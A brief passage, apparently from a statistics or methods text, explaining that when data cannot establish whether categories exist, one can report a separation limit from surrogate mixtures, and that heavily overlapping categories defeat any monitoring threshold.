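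Sometimes the data aren't enough to determine whether categories exist. The result to report is then a limit, such as "no equal groups more than 3σ apart along the directions tested", which the surrogate mixtures can supply. For monitoring, this limit can matter more than whether categories exist, because no threshold reliably separates categories that overlap heavily, even if they are real.
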